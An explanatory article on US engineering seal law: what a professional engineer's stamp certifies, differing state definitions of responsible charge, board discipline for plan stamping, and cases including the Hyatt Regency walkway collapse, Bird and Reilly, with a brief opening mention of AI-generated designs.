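# Plan stamping: engineers who seal designs they did not supervise, and what their discipline suggests for AI-generated designs

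## What an engineer's seal certifies and who enforces it

In the United States, a builder may not work from many kinds of engineering drawings until a licensed engineer has signed and sealed them. By applying the seal, an official mark also called a stamp, the engineer takes professional responsibility for the document. In most states, engineers may seal only work that they did themselves or directed. Sealing any other work is called plan stamping, or rubber stamping, and an engineer can lose their licence for it. Engineers can now also get designs from AI systems, which again raises the question of whether the engineer who sealed a design directed the work.

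### The licence and the seal

Each state licenses its own engineers through a board, which grants the professional engineer (PE) licence based on education, examinations and experience, hears complaints against licensees, and can restrict or revoke their licences. Boards consist mostly of members of the professions they regulate. On North Carolina's board, for example, seven of the nine members are engineers or land surveyors and two represent the public. The boards' national association, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), provides the common examinations. It also drafts a template statute, the *Model Law* (2023), that states may adopt, so state laws are similar but not identical.

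California requires a licence to practise only civil, electrical and mechanical engineering. Anyone may practise chemical or nuclear engineering there, though only licensees may use those titles. Any civil engineer may design most structures, but hospitals and public schools need a structural engineer, who holds an additional licence.

In California, an engineer's seal shows the engineer's name, licence number and branch, and the engineer adds a signature and a date. Section 6735 of the California Business and Professions Code requires the seal, signature and date on every sheet of civil engineering plans issued for construction. Drafts need only the engineer's name and licence number, with a note such as "not for construction". The state's Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists (BPELSG) explains in its *Guide to Engineering & Land Surveying for City and County Officials*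 that the seal, signature and date mean a document is finished and reviewed, or ready for release.

A seal certifies that a document is final and that a named licensee was in responsible charge of it, meaning that he or she controlled its engineering decisions. In an ethics column for the trade magazine Design World, the engineer Alicia Lomas went further and called the seal an assertion that the engineer understands the work's assumptions, limits and consequences. That is her opinion, but it follows fairly naturally from responsible charge, since nobody can control decisions they do not understand.

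### From the first drawings to a finished house

Suppose a family in California wants a two-storey wood-frame house with a very wide glass opening along the back of the ground floor. They can hire anyone to draw it, because section 6737.1 of the same code lets unlicensed people design wood-frame houses of up to two storeys and a basement. The framing must follow the building code's conventional rules, which are instructions and tables for ordinary timber construction. The designer must sign the plans, according to the City of Santa Clara's *When is a California Licensed Professional Engineer or Registered Architect Required?* (2026), but has no seal to put on them.

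Suppose the glass opening is too wide for the tables. The building official must then require a licensed engineer or architect to design that portion and to stamp and sign its documents. The engineer calculates the loads above the opening, sizes a beam and its supports, and seals those sheets. The designer remains responsible for the rest of the house. An engineer who designs part of a building must mark exactly which part, so the seal on the beam sheets does not certify the stairs or the roof. The engineer of record is the person whose seal is on a project's design documents, and on this house that engineer is responsible only for the beam and its supports.

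At this step the seal adds a named, qualified person's judgement about a problem the code does not readily answer. Nobody else on the project has to know how the engineer designed the beam, or whether a drafter copied it from another job.

The family then applies for a building permit, and the city's building department reviews the plans. If a document needs a seal, the department will not issue the permit without it. The City of Downey, for example, cites the state's architecture statute and requires the seal on every sheet for which the licensee is responsible. BPELSG encourages building officials to look up the licence to check that the seal is valid, but tells them that the law does not require this.

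Plan review can also be done without engineering judgement. According to BPELSG, a reviewer who only compares the drawings with clear code requirements, using no discretion, is not practising engineering and needs no licence. A reviewer who makes independent engineering judgements is practising engineering, so a licensed engineer must do or direct that review and seal the comments. California law allows either kind of review. On the family's house, a reviewer of the first kind could confirm that the drawings meet the code's explicit requirements without reworking the engineer's analysis.

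Ohio treats a design's compliance separately from the question of who prepared it. Under the Ohio Building Code's *Administration* (2023), building officials may approve plans only if a building that followed them would comply with the code. *Ohio's "Seal Law" 19 Years Later* (2014), from the state's Board of Building Standards, which writes that code, tells local departments how to handle suspicious seals. A department that finds that an engineer stamped somebody else's drawings may pass the information to the registration board, but it must still approve the drawings if they are otherwise entitled to approval. This is reasonable because a design can be sound even when its seal is improper, but it also means that good evidence of plan stamping does not by itself stop construction.

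Ohio relies more on the seal in departments that have no full-time staff certified to review plans, where the reviewer is least equipped to find a mistake. In those departments, section 3791.042 of the Ohio Revised Code directs the building official to examine plans and approve them if they conform to the code, were prepared by a licensed architect or engineer, and carry a written certification.

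Once the contractor has the permit, construction begins, and city inspectors compare the work with the approved plans. The engineer may never visit the site. California requires more for public schools. Under section 17329 of its Education Code, the architect or engineer who signed the drawings must usually also have general responsible charge of observing construction. If the family's contractor swaps in a smaller beam without asking, then under section 6735 of the Business and Professions Code the engineer is not responsible for the resulting damage, unless the engineer's own service was also a proximate cause.

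No one in this process has asked the engineer to show that he or she did or directed the work, and no one need have confirmed that the engineer exists. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation from the North Carolina board, reports a rising national trend of forged seals. Members of the public hire "engineers" through freelancer websites and receive drawings that often bear a real engineer's licence number. The fraud often comes to light only when somebody questions the work. Forgery is a different offence from plan stamping, in which the seal is genuine, but both get past a permit counter because no one there has to check who did or directed the work.

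### Which documents need a seal

States differ on which designs need an engineer's seal. California bases its exemptions on the type of work. Unlicensed people may design small wood-frame houses, wood-frame buildings of up to four dwellings, garages that go with them, farm buildings unless the building official sees an undue risk, and interior alterations that don't affect the structure's safety. Many other projects need a stamp, and Santa Clara's list includes new buildings, factories, and storage racks more than eight feet high.

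Ohio instead requires a seal only when the work involves "technical design analysis", which generally means computing loads and stresses. An electrician's drawing for one more circuit on an existing panel needs no seal if demand on the service does not grow, and neither does a drawing for a replacement heating unit that meets the original design loads. Houses for one to three families need no seal in any case. Utah's requirement depends partly on who receives the document, according to the statute text on the legal database Counsel Stack. It covers plans submitted to an official for a building permit and plans that a client could reasonably take as complete and final.

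Much engineering work never carries a seal. In California, a manufacturer's employees may do mechanical and electrical engineering on its own products without a licence, and licensed contractors may design the electrical or mechanical systems they will install. Federal employees are also exempt. Seals appear mostly on designs for buildings and public works, where the people at risk did not choose the designer.

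Architects have a parallel system, with a separate statute and the term "responsible control" instead of "responsible charge." In California, section 5537 of the Business and Professions Code lets unlicensed people design small wood-frame buildings, in the same words as the engineers' statute. If the framing is unconventional, the design needs a seal from either an architect or an engineer. Ohio officials can object that a seal is missing, but only the registration boards can decide which profession should have supplied it.

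### How a board handles a complaint

Permit review does not check who did the work, so enforcement depends on complaints, which anyone may file. According to Evans, members of the public brought 47 percent of North Carolina's engineering cases in fiscal year 2025, and other PEs brought 21 percent. Inspections departments, whose staff see sealed drawings every day, brought 5 percent.

NCEES's *Investigation and Enforcement Guidelines* (2019) describes the usual course of a case for its member boards, whose statutes vary. Staff first check that the complaint alleges something within the board's authority, and they send technical questions to a board member or an outside expert. NCEES suggests hiding the licensee's name from the board at this stage to limit bias. If the complaint passes this review, it goes to an investigator. For a routine charge of rubber stamping, the investigator gets the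 complainant's evidence, interviews witnesses who might corroborate it, obtains the plans from the city or county building office, and usually asks the accused engineer for an explanation. In North Carolina the engineer has to be able to demonstrate responsible charge, so missing records count against the defence.

Most cases end without a hearing. For a minor or unintentional violation, the board may send a warning letter. For something more serious, it can invite the engineer to an informal conference, typically with one or two board members who will take no part in any later hearing. The conference has no cross-examination, and the board can use whatever the engineer says there in later proceedings. The board's lawyer then drafts a consent order, a settlement that sets out the facts, the violation and the penalty. The engineer can sign it or ask for a hearing, and a signed order needs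 the full board's approval.

A formal hearing is more like a trial. Under the NCEES model, the engineer gets at least 30 days' notice and may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, and a majority of the board decides. In some states, an independent officer presides. Wisconsin's licensing department, DSPS, brings unsettled cases before an administrative law judge, who proposes a decision for the board to review. California does the same. The engineer can then challenge the decision in court. Under NCEES's example procedure, the engineer has 30 days from the last date for reconsideration to petition, and may argue that the board exceeded its jurisdiction, abused its discretion or made findings against the weight of the evidence. The court can uphold the decision, set it aside or send it back.

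The board publishes the result and posts it to Enforcement Exchange, the NCEES database that boards use to learn of one another's disciplinary actions. Other states where the engineer holds a licence may then impose their own penalties. Reporting makes discipline harder to escape by moving, but it also makes a quick settlement less attractive to engineers licensed in many states. NCEES gives the example of an engineer who refused to sign a consent order with a $1,000 fine because he held licences in 15 other states and feared that the total would reach $16,000.

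California's board also issues citations, often with fines, for violations that may not justify suspension or revocation. BPELSG's *Bulletin* (2026) notes that paying the fine is not an admission. If the allegation is negligence or incompetence, Title 16, section 473 of the California Code of Regulations first requires a review by at least one licensee competent in the relevant branch.

### Penalties

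In a formal case, section 6775 of the Business and Professions Code allows California's board to reprove an engineer publicly, suspend the licence for up to two years or revoke it. A companion regulation, 16 CCR 419, sets out how the board should build an order from there. The legal publisher Justia reproduces the text as of March 2024, and its main terms are these:

| Measure | Terms |
|---|---|
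| Reproval | The minimum order |
| Revocation | The maximum order |
| Stayed order with probation | Available where mitigating facts warrant it; at least two years; the board may lift the stay if the engineer breaks a condition |
| Optional conditions of probation | Suspension for up to two years; an examination on state law and board rules; an ethics course; proof that clients and employers in the relevant field have received the decision; proof of restitution |
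| Added for negligence | One to three college-level courses, with a grade of C or better |
| Added for incompetence | The same courses, a fresh licensing examination, and practice only under another engineer's review |

Under the last condition, the reviewing engineer must initial every document next to the probationer's stamp, so one engineer's seal is not enough during probation. Every decision must also deal with recovering the board's investigation and enforcement costs.

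California's penalty regulation has no separate entry for plan stamping. If the board finds negligence in a stamped design, it adds required courses to the penalty. If it proceeds on deceit or on aiding an unlicensed person to practise, which are also grounds under section 6775, the regulation imposes only the general conditions. The charge influences the penalty but doesn't determine it, because the board may depart from the regulation when it thinks public protection requires it. Other states have other sanctions available. The NCEES model includes fines for each count, and NCEES also suggests less usual sanctions, such as making the engineer speak at a professional meeting about how the violation happened.

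Discipline concerns the engineer's licence, and NCEES describes its purpose as protecting the public, not simply punishing the licensee. A disciplinary order gives an injured person no money beyond any restitution. A family whose beam fails has to sue for damages, and the engineer may have no insurance to pay them, because California requires neither liability insurance nor a bond. Boards refer some cases for criminal prosecution, and NCEES specifically mentions unlicensed people who use fraudulent seals. A licensed engineer's conviction for a crime substantially related to the profession is itself a ground for discipline.

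## Responsible charge: what an engineer must do before sealing

An engineer may seal only work done under his or her responsible charge. The NCEES *Model Law* defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. The definition does not specify how much control is enough, or whether carefully reviewing a finished drawing counts as supervision. State boards, a professional society and the courts have developed more detailed tests, which differ on some of the points that matter most for plan stamping.

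Federal highway regulations also use "responsible charge," but for the public employee who oversees a federally funded road project for a government agency. That job is administrative and does not entitle its holder to seal drawings.

### Four definitions

North Carolina's board rewrote its definition of responsible charge in 2024. Under rule 21 NCAC 56 .0701 of the North Carolina Administrative Code, an engineer who delegates work must have "full professional knowledge of and control over the work." The engineer must have the authority to change, reject or approve the work, and must use it throughout the job as well as at the end. The engineer must also know the job's scope, limitations and special requirements firsthand, be able to answer detailed questions about the engineering decisions, and accept full responsibility. Because the engineer has to prove all this, the engineer must keep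 the calculations, drawings and other records.

Before the change, an engineer in North Carolina could take charge only of an employee's work. The old rule also required the engineer, or an employee, to handle all client contacts, control the finances and oversee staff training. Tripp (2024), the board's lawyer, explains in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* that engineers may now direct subcontractors and other outsiders, but that hiring employees and supervising them poorly no longer satisfies the rule. An investigator could check some of the old conditions from a payroll and a contract. It is harder to check whether an engineer really directed a design, which may be why the new rule emphasizes records so heavily.

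The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body with no power over licences, takes a stricter position on timing. Its *Responsible Charge* (Position Statement 10-1778, 2017) describes the engineer in responsible charge as "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must personally make the engineering decisions or direct and control the people who make them. According to NSPE, an engineer who reviews drawings after others have prepared them, without having been involved in the design, has not been in responsible charge. The 2019 revision had a sunset date of September 2022, but NSPE has kept the text on its website.

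California's definition leaves more room for reviewing other people's work. Section 6703 of the California Business and Professions Code defines responsible charge as "independent control and direction" of the work, using initiative, skill and independent judgement. Under 16 CCR 404.1, in BPELSG's *Board Rules and Regulations Relating to the Practices of Professional Engineering* (2023), an engineer in responsible charge "makes or reviews and approves" the decisions that could endanger life, health, property or public welfare. These include which alternatives to compare, which design standards and materials to use, and how to test the result. Before using design criteria or a technical recommendation from somebody else, the engineer must determine whether it applies to the project. An engineer who approves other people's decisions must do so "prior to their implementation".

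The regulation does not define "implementation". If it means construction, an engineer could approve a junior's finished design in one sitting, as long as construction had not started. If it means carrying a decision into the next stage of the design, the engineer has to approve the choice of a beam before anyone details the supports around it. Elsewhere the regulation refers to decisions made "during the individual's participation in the project", which fits the second reading slightly better but does not rule out the first.

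Suppose an unlicensed assistant in the engineer's office chooses the beam for the California house with the wide glass opening, calculates its supports and draws the sheets without direction. The engineer first sees the work when it is complete, recalculates the beam, approves everything and seals it the same afternoon. On the first reading, the engineer has met California's timing requirement. The engineer's conduct would still violate North Carolina's rule, which calls for direction throughout the development of the work, and NSPE's position, even if the beam is sound.

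The four texts can be compared on five elements:

| Element | NCEES | North Carolina Administrative Code | NSPE | BPELSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over decisions | "Direct control" | Authority to change, reject or approve | Makes the decisions, or directs and controls those who do | Makes the decisions, or reviews and approves them |
| Involvement while the work is under way | Implied by "personal supervision" | Required throughout | Required from start to finish; later review alone is not enough | Approval before implementation |
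| Knowledge of the content | Not stated | Full professional knowledge | Not stated | Enough to make or approve the decisions |
| Competence in the subject | Not in the definition | Required by another paragraph of the same rule | Not in the statement; required by NSPE's ethics code | Required by a separate regulation, 16 CCR 415 |
| Ability to answer for the work | Not stated | Detailed answers, plus records | Not stated | Detailed answers to competent licensees |

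### How the elements work separately

An engineer can know a set of drawings well and still lack authority over the decisions in them. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review (BER), which publishes advisory opinions, considered such a case in *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* (Case 20-2). A public agency's staff chose the repair method for each segment of its underground utility lines, and a consulting firm drew the plans from those choices. The firm asked for data on the lines' condition but did not receive them. The firm's engineer was qualified to design such repairs and had reviewed the drawings, but only to check that they matched the agency's directions. The BER concluded that the engineer could not ethically seal the drawings and that the agency's own engineers would be better suited to do so.

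Under California's regulation, someone in a hierarchy of engineers is in responsible charge only if he or she exercises independent engineering judgement. A senior job title is not enough, and accounting, marketing and personnel duties do not affect whether someone qualifies.

The texts differ most on how involved the engineer must be while the work is under way. The Wisconsin Administrative Code (1975) excluded from its definition both "casual review or inspection" of prepared plans and accepting responsibility for work without controlling it. That wording may leave room for a thorough review, but NSPE's makes no exception for a careful reviewer who had no part in the design. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Professional engineers* requires the engineer to provide "regular and effective supervision" through personal direction and quality control, and to keep records that show it. Supervision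 that begins only at the end of the work would probably not count as regular.

Oregon instead lists what an engineer in charge does. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to have done substantially all of the following: set the work methods and quality controls, communicated with clients, reviewed designs, corrected errors and made changes. An engineer could do several of these after someone else had finished a draft, but it would be too late to choose how the work would proceed.

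The engineer must also know the content of the design, because an engineer can give orders without understanding their consequences. A rule text published in the Florida Administrative Register also requires the engineer to know personally the technical abilities of the people doing the work and be satisfied that they are sufficient. This allows the engineer to rely on a skilled designer for some things. The same text requires the engineer to be able to review the design at any time.

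North Carolina lets an engineer accept a project that goes beyond his or her field only if other licensed and competent people do the parts outside it. California's section 415 is a little looser. It lets an engineer supervise other engineers who work outside the supervisor's own field, and sign plans that include their work if they are competent in it. The BER had been stricter with a chemical engineer who took a job as a county surveyor. He would have overseen surveying reports and highway improvements while qualified people prepared the documents, but the panel still found it unethical to accept the job. California's rule and the BER's decision conflict less than they seem to, because a Californian supervisor who exercises no engineering judgement over the work is not in responsible charge of it.

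A board can test the last element most directly. In California, the engineer must be able to answer questions from licensees competent in the relevant field about matters such as the design criteria, methods of analysis, choice of materials and cost of alternatives. The answers are meant to show that the engineer made or approved the design choices and knew enough to do so, and the engineer does not have to prove that those choices were the best ones.

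An able engineer who first saw a design after it was finished could study it for a day and then answer most of the test's questions. Good answers are therefore better evidence that an engineer understands the design than that they were involved in the work. To establish involvement, an investigator needs dated records, such as marked-up drafts or messages about loads.

Section 5535.1 of California's Business and Professions Code defines responsible control for architects as the amount of control over the content of documents, during their preparation, that architects ordinarily exercise when they meet the professional standard of care. This wording is clearer about timing than California's engineering regulation, but it leaves the amount of control to custom. O'Beirne (2024) notes in *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals* that several design professions work under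 such requirements and that their meaning varies with the applicable law. Wisconsin's 1975 rule used a single definition for architects and engineers.

### A large staff, a distant supervisor and a late change

In 2016, Stacey Smith, an engineer and former member of North Carolina's board, wrote ten questions to test whether an engineer is in responsible charge. Tripp reprints them as still relevant. They include whether the engineer sets the criteria, can require changes, takes part from start to finish, knows the designers' abilities and methods, and spends enough time during the work to understand the details. An engineer can do well on most of them and still fail the test, as the chief engineer in a 1980s ethics case did.

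That case is NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer* (BER Case 86-2). The chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans prepared by licensed engineers, who did not seal them, and by unlicensed graduates. He helped set the concept and design requirements of each project, reviewed elements of it as it progressed, and answered technical questions. But the firm had so many projects that he found it impossible to check any design in detail. He believed he didn't need to, because he trusted the people he had hired.

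The BER accepted that a large firm needs a chief engineer who guides other people's work in this way, but it objected to his sealing the plans. Under NSPE's ethics code, the engineers who prepared each technical segment should seal it. Licensed engineers should directly supervise the unlicensed graduates and seal their work. The BER concluded that the chief engineer could not ethically seal plans that somebody else had prepared or that he had not checked thoroughly.

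The conclusion is badly drafted. Read literally, it forbids an engineer to seal anything a subordinate prepared, even if the engineer supervised the work closely. That contradicts the panel's own reliance on the NCEES definition. The BER corrected this in Case 90-6, allowing an engineer to seal plans that others had prepared if he had directed the work and checked it "in some detail". Under the corrected version, an engineer still has to look at the design, even if he generally trusts his staff.

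Physical distance matters much less. California's regulation lets an engineer review and approve decisions either in person or through communication devices, and North Carolina's old rule expressly allowed supervision by means other than face-to-face contact. Smith asks whether the engineer is close to the designers or can readily reach them. So an engineer in Sacramento can be in responsible charge of work by a designer in San Diego. She might set the loads and the design method on the first day, approve the main members on a video call before the designer details the connections, and return two marked-up drafts. If her first contact with the job were an emailed set of finished sheets, she would not meet North Carolina's rule even if the designer sat in the next room.

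Distance makes some of the requirements harder to meet. An engineer supervising remotely sees less of how the designer works, which matters if she has to know the designer's abilities. But supervision by email and video leaves better evidence than an in-person conversation, and in North Carolina or New Jersey that evidence could decide the case.

A late change is a different problem, because the engineer may have done everything properly until then. Suppose the engineer on the California house directed the beam design from the beginning and approved the final sheets. The supplier then runs out of the specified beam, and a drafter substitutes another on the morning the engineer is to apply the seal. The engineer was in responsible charge of every decision except that one. The selection of materials is one of the decisions California's regulation lists, so the engineer has to approve the substitution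 too.

If a second engineer makes the change, California's regulation requires that engineer to be in responsible charge only of the modification and the parts of the project it affects. The original engineer generally remains responsible for the original work. In North Carolina, according to guidance summarised by the American Council of Engineering Companies, an engineer who replaces an unavailable one can take responsibility for the whole document or only for the revisions. An engineer who chooses only the revisions must identify, sign, seal and date them. In practice, it is difficult to judge how far the effects of a change extend. A heavier beam may need different supports, which may need a different foundation, so an engineer who checks only the beam can miss a failure elsewhere in the structure.

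### The Hyatt Regency case

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The resulting case, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988), concerned a late design change and whether engineers can pass on the responsibility that comes with a seal.

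G.C.E. International had contracted to do all the structural engineering for the hotel. Its president, Jack Gillum, put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, an employee under Gillum's supervision, was the project engineer. Havens Steel Company, the fabricator, made the steel parts from the engineers' drawings.

In the original design, six steel rods ran from the atrium roof down through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway below it. Each walkway hung from the rods independently. Havens had trouble fabricating this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods, one from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway and another from there to the second-floor walkway. The lower walkway would hang from the upper one, so the upper walkway's connections would carry twice the load.

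A technician at G.C.E. noticed the change from one rod to two on the shop drawings, the fabricator's detailed drawings of the parts it will make, and asked Duncan about it. Duncan replied that two rods were basically the same as one. The court thought it reasonable to infer that he had not made the calculations needed to know whether the new arrangement was sound. The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of such connections, and nobody did one. Even the connections in the original drawings had not met the city's building code.

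G.C.E. had another chance to find the mistake when the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid the firm to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory. The walkways fell about a year after the hotel was finished, when the fourth-floor connections gave way.

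Missouri's licensing board filed its complaint in 1984. After 27 days of hearings, an administrative commission found both engineers guilty of misconduct and of gross negligence, which it defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The board revoked their licences and the firm's certificate. They appealed, arguing in part that structural engineers customarily leave the design of some steel connections to the fabricator. Duncan testified that he had intended Havens to design these connections. The commission found that his drawings presented them as already designed, and that Havens had relied on that.

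The court held that the custom was irrelevant. Under the Missouri statute of the time, an engineer who sealed any document for a project became responsible for all of its engineering unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming the other documents, which Gillum had not done. The statute also exempted a fabricator's employees from licensing, so the board could not discipline them, and the judges found it inconceivable that the legislature meant to let a licensed engineer shed responsibility for their decisions. They added that the legislature could authorise engineers to rely on fabricators in this way but had not done so.

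Gillum also argued that, because the statute described a licence as a personal right, he could not lose his through another person's negligence. The court answered that an engineer has a "non-delegable duty" of responsibility for projects he seals, and that discipline exists to protect the public, not to punish. In any case, the commission had found Gillum himself at fault for sealing a critical drawing without reviewing it or making sure that anybody else had.

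The engineers also argued that one of their errors, failing to specify high-strength rods, had not caused the collapse, because the rods held. The court replied that they had breached their duty when the defective design went into the building with their approval, and that the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen. This reasoning matters for plan stamping, where the building is often sound and the complaint is about how the plans came to be sealed.

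Under *Duncan*, a Missouri engineer who delegates work remains responsible for it. The case gives less guidance on how much supervision entitles an engineer to seal, because the engineers had failed to check a design that was plainly theirs to check. It also depends on one state's statute. According to the trade magazine Building Enclosure, Florida and New York encourage designers to delegate parts of a design along with the responsibility, while Missouri and Mississippi do not let the designer of record shift that responsibility. Missouri has since adopted a delegation procedure in its Code of State Regulations. A specialty engineer seals the delegated part, and the engineer of record must review it and confirm in writing that it meets the project's written requirements.

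The Supreme Court of Missouri returned to the supervision question in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers* (2008). An architect designed a warehouse and office, then refused to seal the plans until the builder paid an extra $17,000. The builder hired Bird, a licensed engineer, to finish the job. Bird reviewed the architect's plans, did structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof structure, moved a doorway and sealed every page. Nobody claimed the result was substandard, but the board suspended his licence for three years because he had not supervised the architect.

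The court unanimously reversed. It held that the supervision requirement protects the public from the work of unlicensed subordinates and does not apply to work by another licensee. An engineer who thoroughly reviews and modifies a licensed architect's plans, and takes responsibility for all of them, has "prepared" them under the statute. The judges described the fault in *Duncan* as a failure to review, not a failure to supervise.

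On this view, an engineer does not need to have been present from conception to completion, which is hard to reconcile with NSPE's position. But the conflict is narrower than it appears, because Bird did a good deal of design work himself and was not only a reviewer. The decision also does not support an engineer who reviews an unlicensed person's finished design, since the court kept the requirement of direct supervision for that case. New York instead lets a licensee seal some outside work after a written evaluation.

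### Can the head of a large firm comply?

Case 86-2 provoked an objection that applies to every strict reading of responsible charge. The BER reported in Case 20-2 that many engineers thought the earlier case's conclusion contradicted normal practice and would put a large number of them in breach of the ethics code. The head of a firm with dozens of projects cannot follow each one closely. If personal supervision means detailed knowledge of every drawing, principals of large firms must either break the rule or stop sealing.

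The BER conceded some ground to customary practice. Its members wrote that the code must not impose "an impossible or idealistic standard", and the phrase "in some detail" in Case 90-6 came out of that concession. In *Duncan*, the court refused to let custom or "bottom line" necessity change what the statute required. Both approaches made sense in their settings, because the BER was interpreting a voluntary code that depends on engineers' acceptance, while the court was applying a statute. An engineer facing a licensing board should expect the court's approach, at least where the statute is clear.

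A better reply to the objection is that the principal does not have to apply the seal. In a firm with enough licensed staff, the engineer who directed each part can seal it, as the BER recommended in 1986. NSPE's ethics code also lets one engineer take responsibility for coordinating an entire project and seal the documents for all of it, if the engineers who prepared the technical segments have sealed their own. The drawback is that mistakes can then occur where the segments meet. This happened with the Hyatt connections, which each side said it had expected the other to design. A principal who coordinates the work still has to find out who is designing what.

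The definitions also allow delegation. North Carolina's rule expressly covers an engineer who delegates tasks, NSPE accepts decisions by people under the engineer's direction and control, and California lets the engineer approve decisions that others have made. Gillum was criticized in *Duncan* because he neither reviewed the drawing nor made sure that someone else had, and a busy principal could have done at least the second. So the objection holds against the literal conclusion of Case 86-2, but not really against the other texts.

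None of these texts limits how many designs or designers one engineer may take charge of, or sets minimum hours for each design. Smith's question is whether the engineer spent "sufficient time", and the BER asks for a check in "some detail". So a board that suspects an engineer has taken on too much has to examine particular jobs, by questioning the engineer about the decisions in them and asking for the records.

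## Sealing work prepared by others: what is allowed and what is plan stamping

Engineers sometimes have to work with designs they did not supervise. The original engineer may die halfway through a project, or a restaurant chain may want the same building in another state. Several states let a second engineer seal such a design after doing certain engineering work and keeping certain records. Sealing it without meeting these requirements is plan stamping.

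### How states define the offence

In Hawaii, engineers commit plan stamping if they seal, stamp or certify a document that they neither prepared nor supervised. The Hawaii Board of Professional Engineers, Architects, Surveyors, and Landscape Architects reminded licensees in its *Notice Regarding "Plan Stamping" & Consumer Resources* (2025) that this is misconduct. The definition does not depend on whether the design was sound, whether the engineer took money for the seal or whether anyone meant to deceive. The board can suspend or revoke the licence and fine the engineer $500 to $1,000 per violation, and each day of violation counts as a separate offence.

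Hawaii's rules let engineers supervise work in two ways. They can exercise direct control over it, in person or through communication devices, with detailed professional knowledge of it. Or they can "substantially redraft, redraw, redesign, or recalculate" the documents. The second way isn't supervision in the ordinary sense, since the engineer may never have met the designer, but Hawaii accepts the rework in place of control. Either way, the engineer must be responsible for all the work within his or her discipline.

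This changes the result for the engineer in the previous section who first saw an assistant's beam design when it was complete, recalculated it and sealed it the same afternoon. In Hawaii, sealing the design could be lawful if the recalculation was substantial, but it would be plan stamping if the engineer had only read through the sheets.

Section 5582.1 of the California Business and Professions Code, *Affixing signature to plans not prepared by licensee*, lets the state discipline architects for two kinds of misconduct that often occur together. The first is signing plans that the architect neither prepared nor had under responsible control. The second is letting others use the architect's name to help someone evade the licensing law. An architect who signs a licensed colleague's finished drawings, having had no control over them, commits only the first offence, since the colleague is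 not evading the licensing law. An architect who is paid by an unlicensed designer for the signature probably commits both.

Because Section 5582.1 does not mention recalculation, an architect who had thoroughly reworked someone else's drawings would have to argue that the rework counted as preparing them, as the engineer Bird argued successfully in Missouri.

### New York's written evaluation

New York lets design professionals seal other people's work if they review it thoroughly and write down what they reviewed. Under 8 NYCRR 29.3, a licensee commits unprofessional conduct by sealing documents for services they neither performed nor thoroughly reviewed. If the documents come from anyone except the licensee or an employee under their direct supervision, failing to prepare a thorough written evaluation and keep it for at least six years is a separate violation.

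The New York State Education Department's guideline for engineers, *Professional Seals and Signatures*, gives the example of a family in New York that orders house plans by mail from a company in another state. If the family asks an engineer to seal the plans, the engineer would proceed roughly as follows.

The engineer first finds out who drew the plans and in what circumstances. Besides mail-order plans, the guideline lists plans that an owner or the owner's employee drew for the owner's own building, a corporation's plans for its franchisees, and prefabricated structures. The New York State Education Department's guideline for architects, *Sealing and Signing of Work Prepared by Others*, adds the documents of a dead or incapacitated practitioner and homes of up to 1,500 square feet where the local authority requires a seal. Neither list is exhaustive. But the rule does not authorise unlicensed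 people to practise. If an unlicensed local firm had designed the house for the family, the engineer should report the firm to the department.

The engineer then checks the drawings, specifications and calculations against local, state and federal codes and professional standards. The plans must also be specific to the site. For a mail-order house, that would probably mean checking the foundation against the soil on the family's lot and the roof against the local snow load. If something is missing or wrong, the engineer can correct the documents or add new ones.

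The engineer records this work in the evaluation, which identifies the project, the client, the person who prepared the plans, and each document with its date of issue. It also covers the calculations and the codes and standards that the engineer used. The engineer must date, sign and seal the evaluation itself. The department gives architects a more detailed list of contents, which includes wall sections and schematic plumbing plans. It also expects their evaluation to address structural, plumbing and energy analyses, including any that the reviewer provides.

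The engineer seals the plans only after evaluating them, and may then be accepting responsibility for all of them as if he or she had prepared them. An engineer who has reviewed only part of the work should say so on the sealed documents. The guideline for architects says that officials who receive the plans may ask for a copy of the evaluation. Both guidelines are advisory, so an engineer who departs from them commits misconduct only if he or she also breaks a law or rule.

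### Reilly v. Board of Regents

A New York appeals court applied the rule in 1998, in a case more about the paperwork than the design. According to the opinion in *Reilly v. Board of Regents* on FindLaw, Thomas Reilly, a licensed engineer, had reviewed, signed and sealed plans someone else had prepared for renovating a building in the Town of Huntington.

The state charged Reilly with failing to compile and keep a thorough written evaluation, not with sealing someone else's work. The record contained two sets of drawings with his seal, dated 20 April and 3 June 1991. He admitted that he had written only one evaluation, dated 13 April, which predated both sets. The evaluation also lacked his seal and did not clearly identify the person or organisation for which he had written it.

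The court upheld the finding against him on those facts. It listed the dates without comment, but they matter to anyone using the procedure, because an evaluation written in April cannot cover changes made in May. An engineer who receives revised drawings has to evaluate them again before sealing them.

Reilly argued in his defence that the plans had a limited purpose. He said the owner's side wanted the building department to reject the permit application so that they could seek a variance (an exemption from a requirement) from the State Board of Review. The hearing panel had taken extensive testimony on this defence and rejected it. The court found the rejection reasonable, partly because nothing on the plans showed a limited purpose.

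He received a $1,000 fine and a year's probation, during which he had to take a course on ethics for the design professions. The court rejected his claim that the penalty was disproportionate.

If Reilly had written and kept two complete evaluations, the charge against him would have failed, even though he neither drew the plans nor directed the person who did. The opinion contains no finding that the design was dangerous or that his review was careless. It also does not establish that his review was adequate, because the state never charged him with a poor review and the court considered only whether substantial evidence supported the state's findings. Under NSPE's stricter standard, even perfect evaluations would not have been enough, because he had no part in the design.

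### Successor engineers

Florida has a separate procedure for an engineer who takes over documents that another engineer has already sealed. Section 471.025 of the Florida Statutes, *Seals* (2024), requires the successor engineer to be able to re-create all of the original engineer's work independently. Rule 61G15-27.001 of the Florida Administrative Code, *Procedures for a Successor Professional Engineer Adopting As Their Own the Work*, sets out the steps.

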